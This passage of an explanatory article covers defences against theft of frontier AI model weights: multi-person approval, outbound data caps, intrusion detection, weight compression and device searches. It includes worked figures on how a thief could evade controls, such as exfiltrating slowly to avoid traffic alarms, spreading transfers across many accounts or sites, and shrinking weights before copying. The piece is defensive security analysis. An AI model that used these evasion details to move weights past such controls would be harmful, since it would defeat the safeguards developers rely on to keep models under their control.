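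Approval by several people protects against one dishonest employee or one stolen account. At level 3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve copying the full weights. Level 4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that gives access to the weights. Without the delay, an intruder who controlled several employees' computers could propose a change and approve it overnight.

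An approval requirement can fail if an attacker is among the approvers, as at XZ Utils, or if someone can bypass them. RAND's experts also warned about emergency access, which may let someone in legal or operations reach every encryption key. These staff may have less technical training than engineers, and an intruder who deceived one of them could avoid the approval process.

Limits on outbound data are the defence that depends least on which route an intruder takes. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, a thief cannot have stolen more than 10 GB, "regardless of their attack vector". The protection is the same whether the thief bribed an engineer or used an unknown flaw, provided that the limit still works and covers every exit.

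In one arrangement RAND suggests for level 3, approved researchers can run any program on the weights but can each take out only 1 GB of results a month. An intruder with one account would need more than 80 years to remove one terabyte. But the proposal allows for, say, 50 accounts, and an intruder who controlled them all could do it in 20 months.

RAND also gives a combined limit of 1% of the weights a year as an example. For a one-terabyte model, that would allow the 50 researchers 10 GB a year between them, or about 17 MB each per month. A developer with a model of this size could not adopt both figures, though the 1% limit would allow each researcher more data if the model were larger.

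Defenders can also detect intruders without listing the routes they might take. The State Department caught Storm-0558 by monitoring its own mailboxes, without knowing that anyone had stolen a key. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) points out that servers running a model behave predictably and do a narrow range of work, which should make unusual activity easier to notice than on an office network. A company can leave a fake copy of the weights where no employee has reason to open it, although many of RAND's experts thought such traps ineffective.

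A company cannot take back copied weights, so it has to act on an alarm before the transfer ends. The water organisation that CISA tested reacted within minutes, while the federal agency had apparently not reacted after months. A limit on outbound data could help either kind of organisation, because it sets the minimum time a thief needs to copy the weights.

### How long it takes to steal one terabyte

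Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte and the only connection out of the data centre carries 10 megabits a second. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying the weights out would take 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days.

A thief may not need to copy the whole terabyte. Rounding each weight to 4 bits shrinks the file to a quarter of its size if the original uses 16 bits per weight. Models often still perform well after this, so RAND tells developers to assume that a thief will do it. Many models also consist partly of "experts", sections that each handle some of the work, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities.

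The last column of the table uses RAND's example limit for level 4, which allows no more than 5% of the weights' size to leave in a year. For this model, that is 50 GB a year, or about 13 kilobits a second.

| What the thief takes | Size | At 10 megabits a second | At 50 GB a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original file | 1 TB | 9 days | 20 years |
| All the weights, rounded to 4 bits | 250 GB | 2.3 days | 5 years |
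| A quarter of the rounded weights | 62.5 GB | 14 hours | 15 months |

The nine days therefore offer much less protection than they seem to. A thief who started on a Friday evening could have the rounded weights before Monday morning. Even nine days may be too few to stop a theft, since Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the stolen Drift tokens 12 days after the intruders began using them.

A patient thief could also avoid attention by sending the data more slowly. At 1% of the connection's capacity, sending the rounded weights would take about 231 days. That is longer than CISA's team spent in the federal agency, but Storm-0558 may have waited far longer to use its key. An alarm that reacts only to sudden increases in traffic would miss such a transfer, so the company also has to total the data sent out over months.

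The strict limit in the last column deals with both problems, but it allows only 50 gigabytes a year. That is about 260 words of uncompressed text a second, far too few for a popular chatbot. A developer could serve more customers by running the model at many sites, each with its own limit. But then an intruder who controlled 20 sites could take a different twentieth of the weights from each and have the whole file in a year.

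RAND's experts had a heated debate about this control. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests a partial solution. Text compresses very well and weights are generally harder to compress, so a developer that compressed its model's answers could set a lower limit without turning customers away. In a stricter version, the most capable model would answer only a limited number of questions from a weaker model, which would then write the text for the customer.

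But compression also helps the thief. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* studies how developers could make weights harder to compress, and proposes limiting transfers between machines inside the data centre as well as transfers out of it. A developer should recalculate its limit whenever researchers find a better way to shrink a model. To allow for such improvements, RAND recommends assuming that the useful part of the weights is at most a tenth of their current size.

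A limit on the network doesn't stop somebody from carrying the weights out of the building on a portable drive. A one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and using one avoids the nine days. At level 3, RAND recommends routine searches for unauthorised devices, for example every month. In the isolated network it describes for level 5, several people must approve anything that leaves, and each storage device must have room for no more than a hundredth of the weights. These rules assume that the guards notice a hidden drive, and a red team could test that by trying to smuggle one out.

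### What developers say they have in place

Developers publish their general approach to protecting weights more readily than details an outsider could check. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes a company that calls Microsoft its technology partner, presumably OpenAI, as saying that it gave outsiders access to its most capable models only through an online interface. This keeps the weights away from customers but does not limit what an employee or an intruder can do inside the company. The statement dates from around the time of RAND's 2023 interim report, so it is not evidence of current practice.

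*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* cites a 2025 Anthropic document in support of limits on outbound data, which suggests that the company has endorsed them. But an endorsed limit may still be too loose to matter. As the example shows, a limit of 10 megabits a second gives very different protection from one of 13 kilobits a second.

The experts RAND interviewed generally understood that many organisations already had many of its measures in place, especially at the lower levels. Level 3 would require bigger changes. It forbids full access to the weights outside an isolated network, but much of the popular software that researchers use to debug models or study how they work needs that access.

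Groups outside RAND have since worked on the highest level, level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for systems that could plausibly withstand the most capable states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI developers, working on such a standard and a technical plan for reaching it. Their participation shows interest, but not that any developer has reached level 5 or promised to.

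RAND accepts that developers cannot responsibly publish everything in their threat models. But some facts would help outsiders without giving an intruder much. A developer could publish how many people can copy the weights, how many must approve a copy, and what share of the weights could be transferred out in a year at the maximum permitted rate. It could also let an independent team try to copy out a harmless file of the same size, and report how far the team got before anyone noticed.
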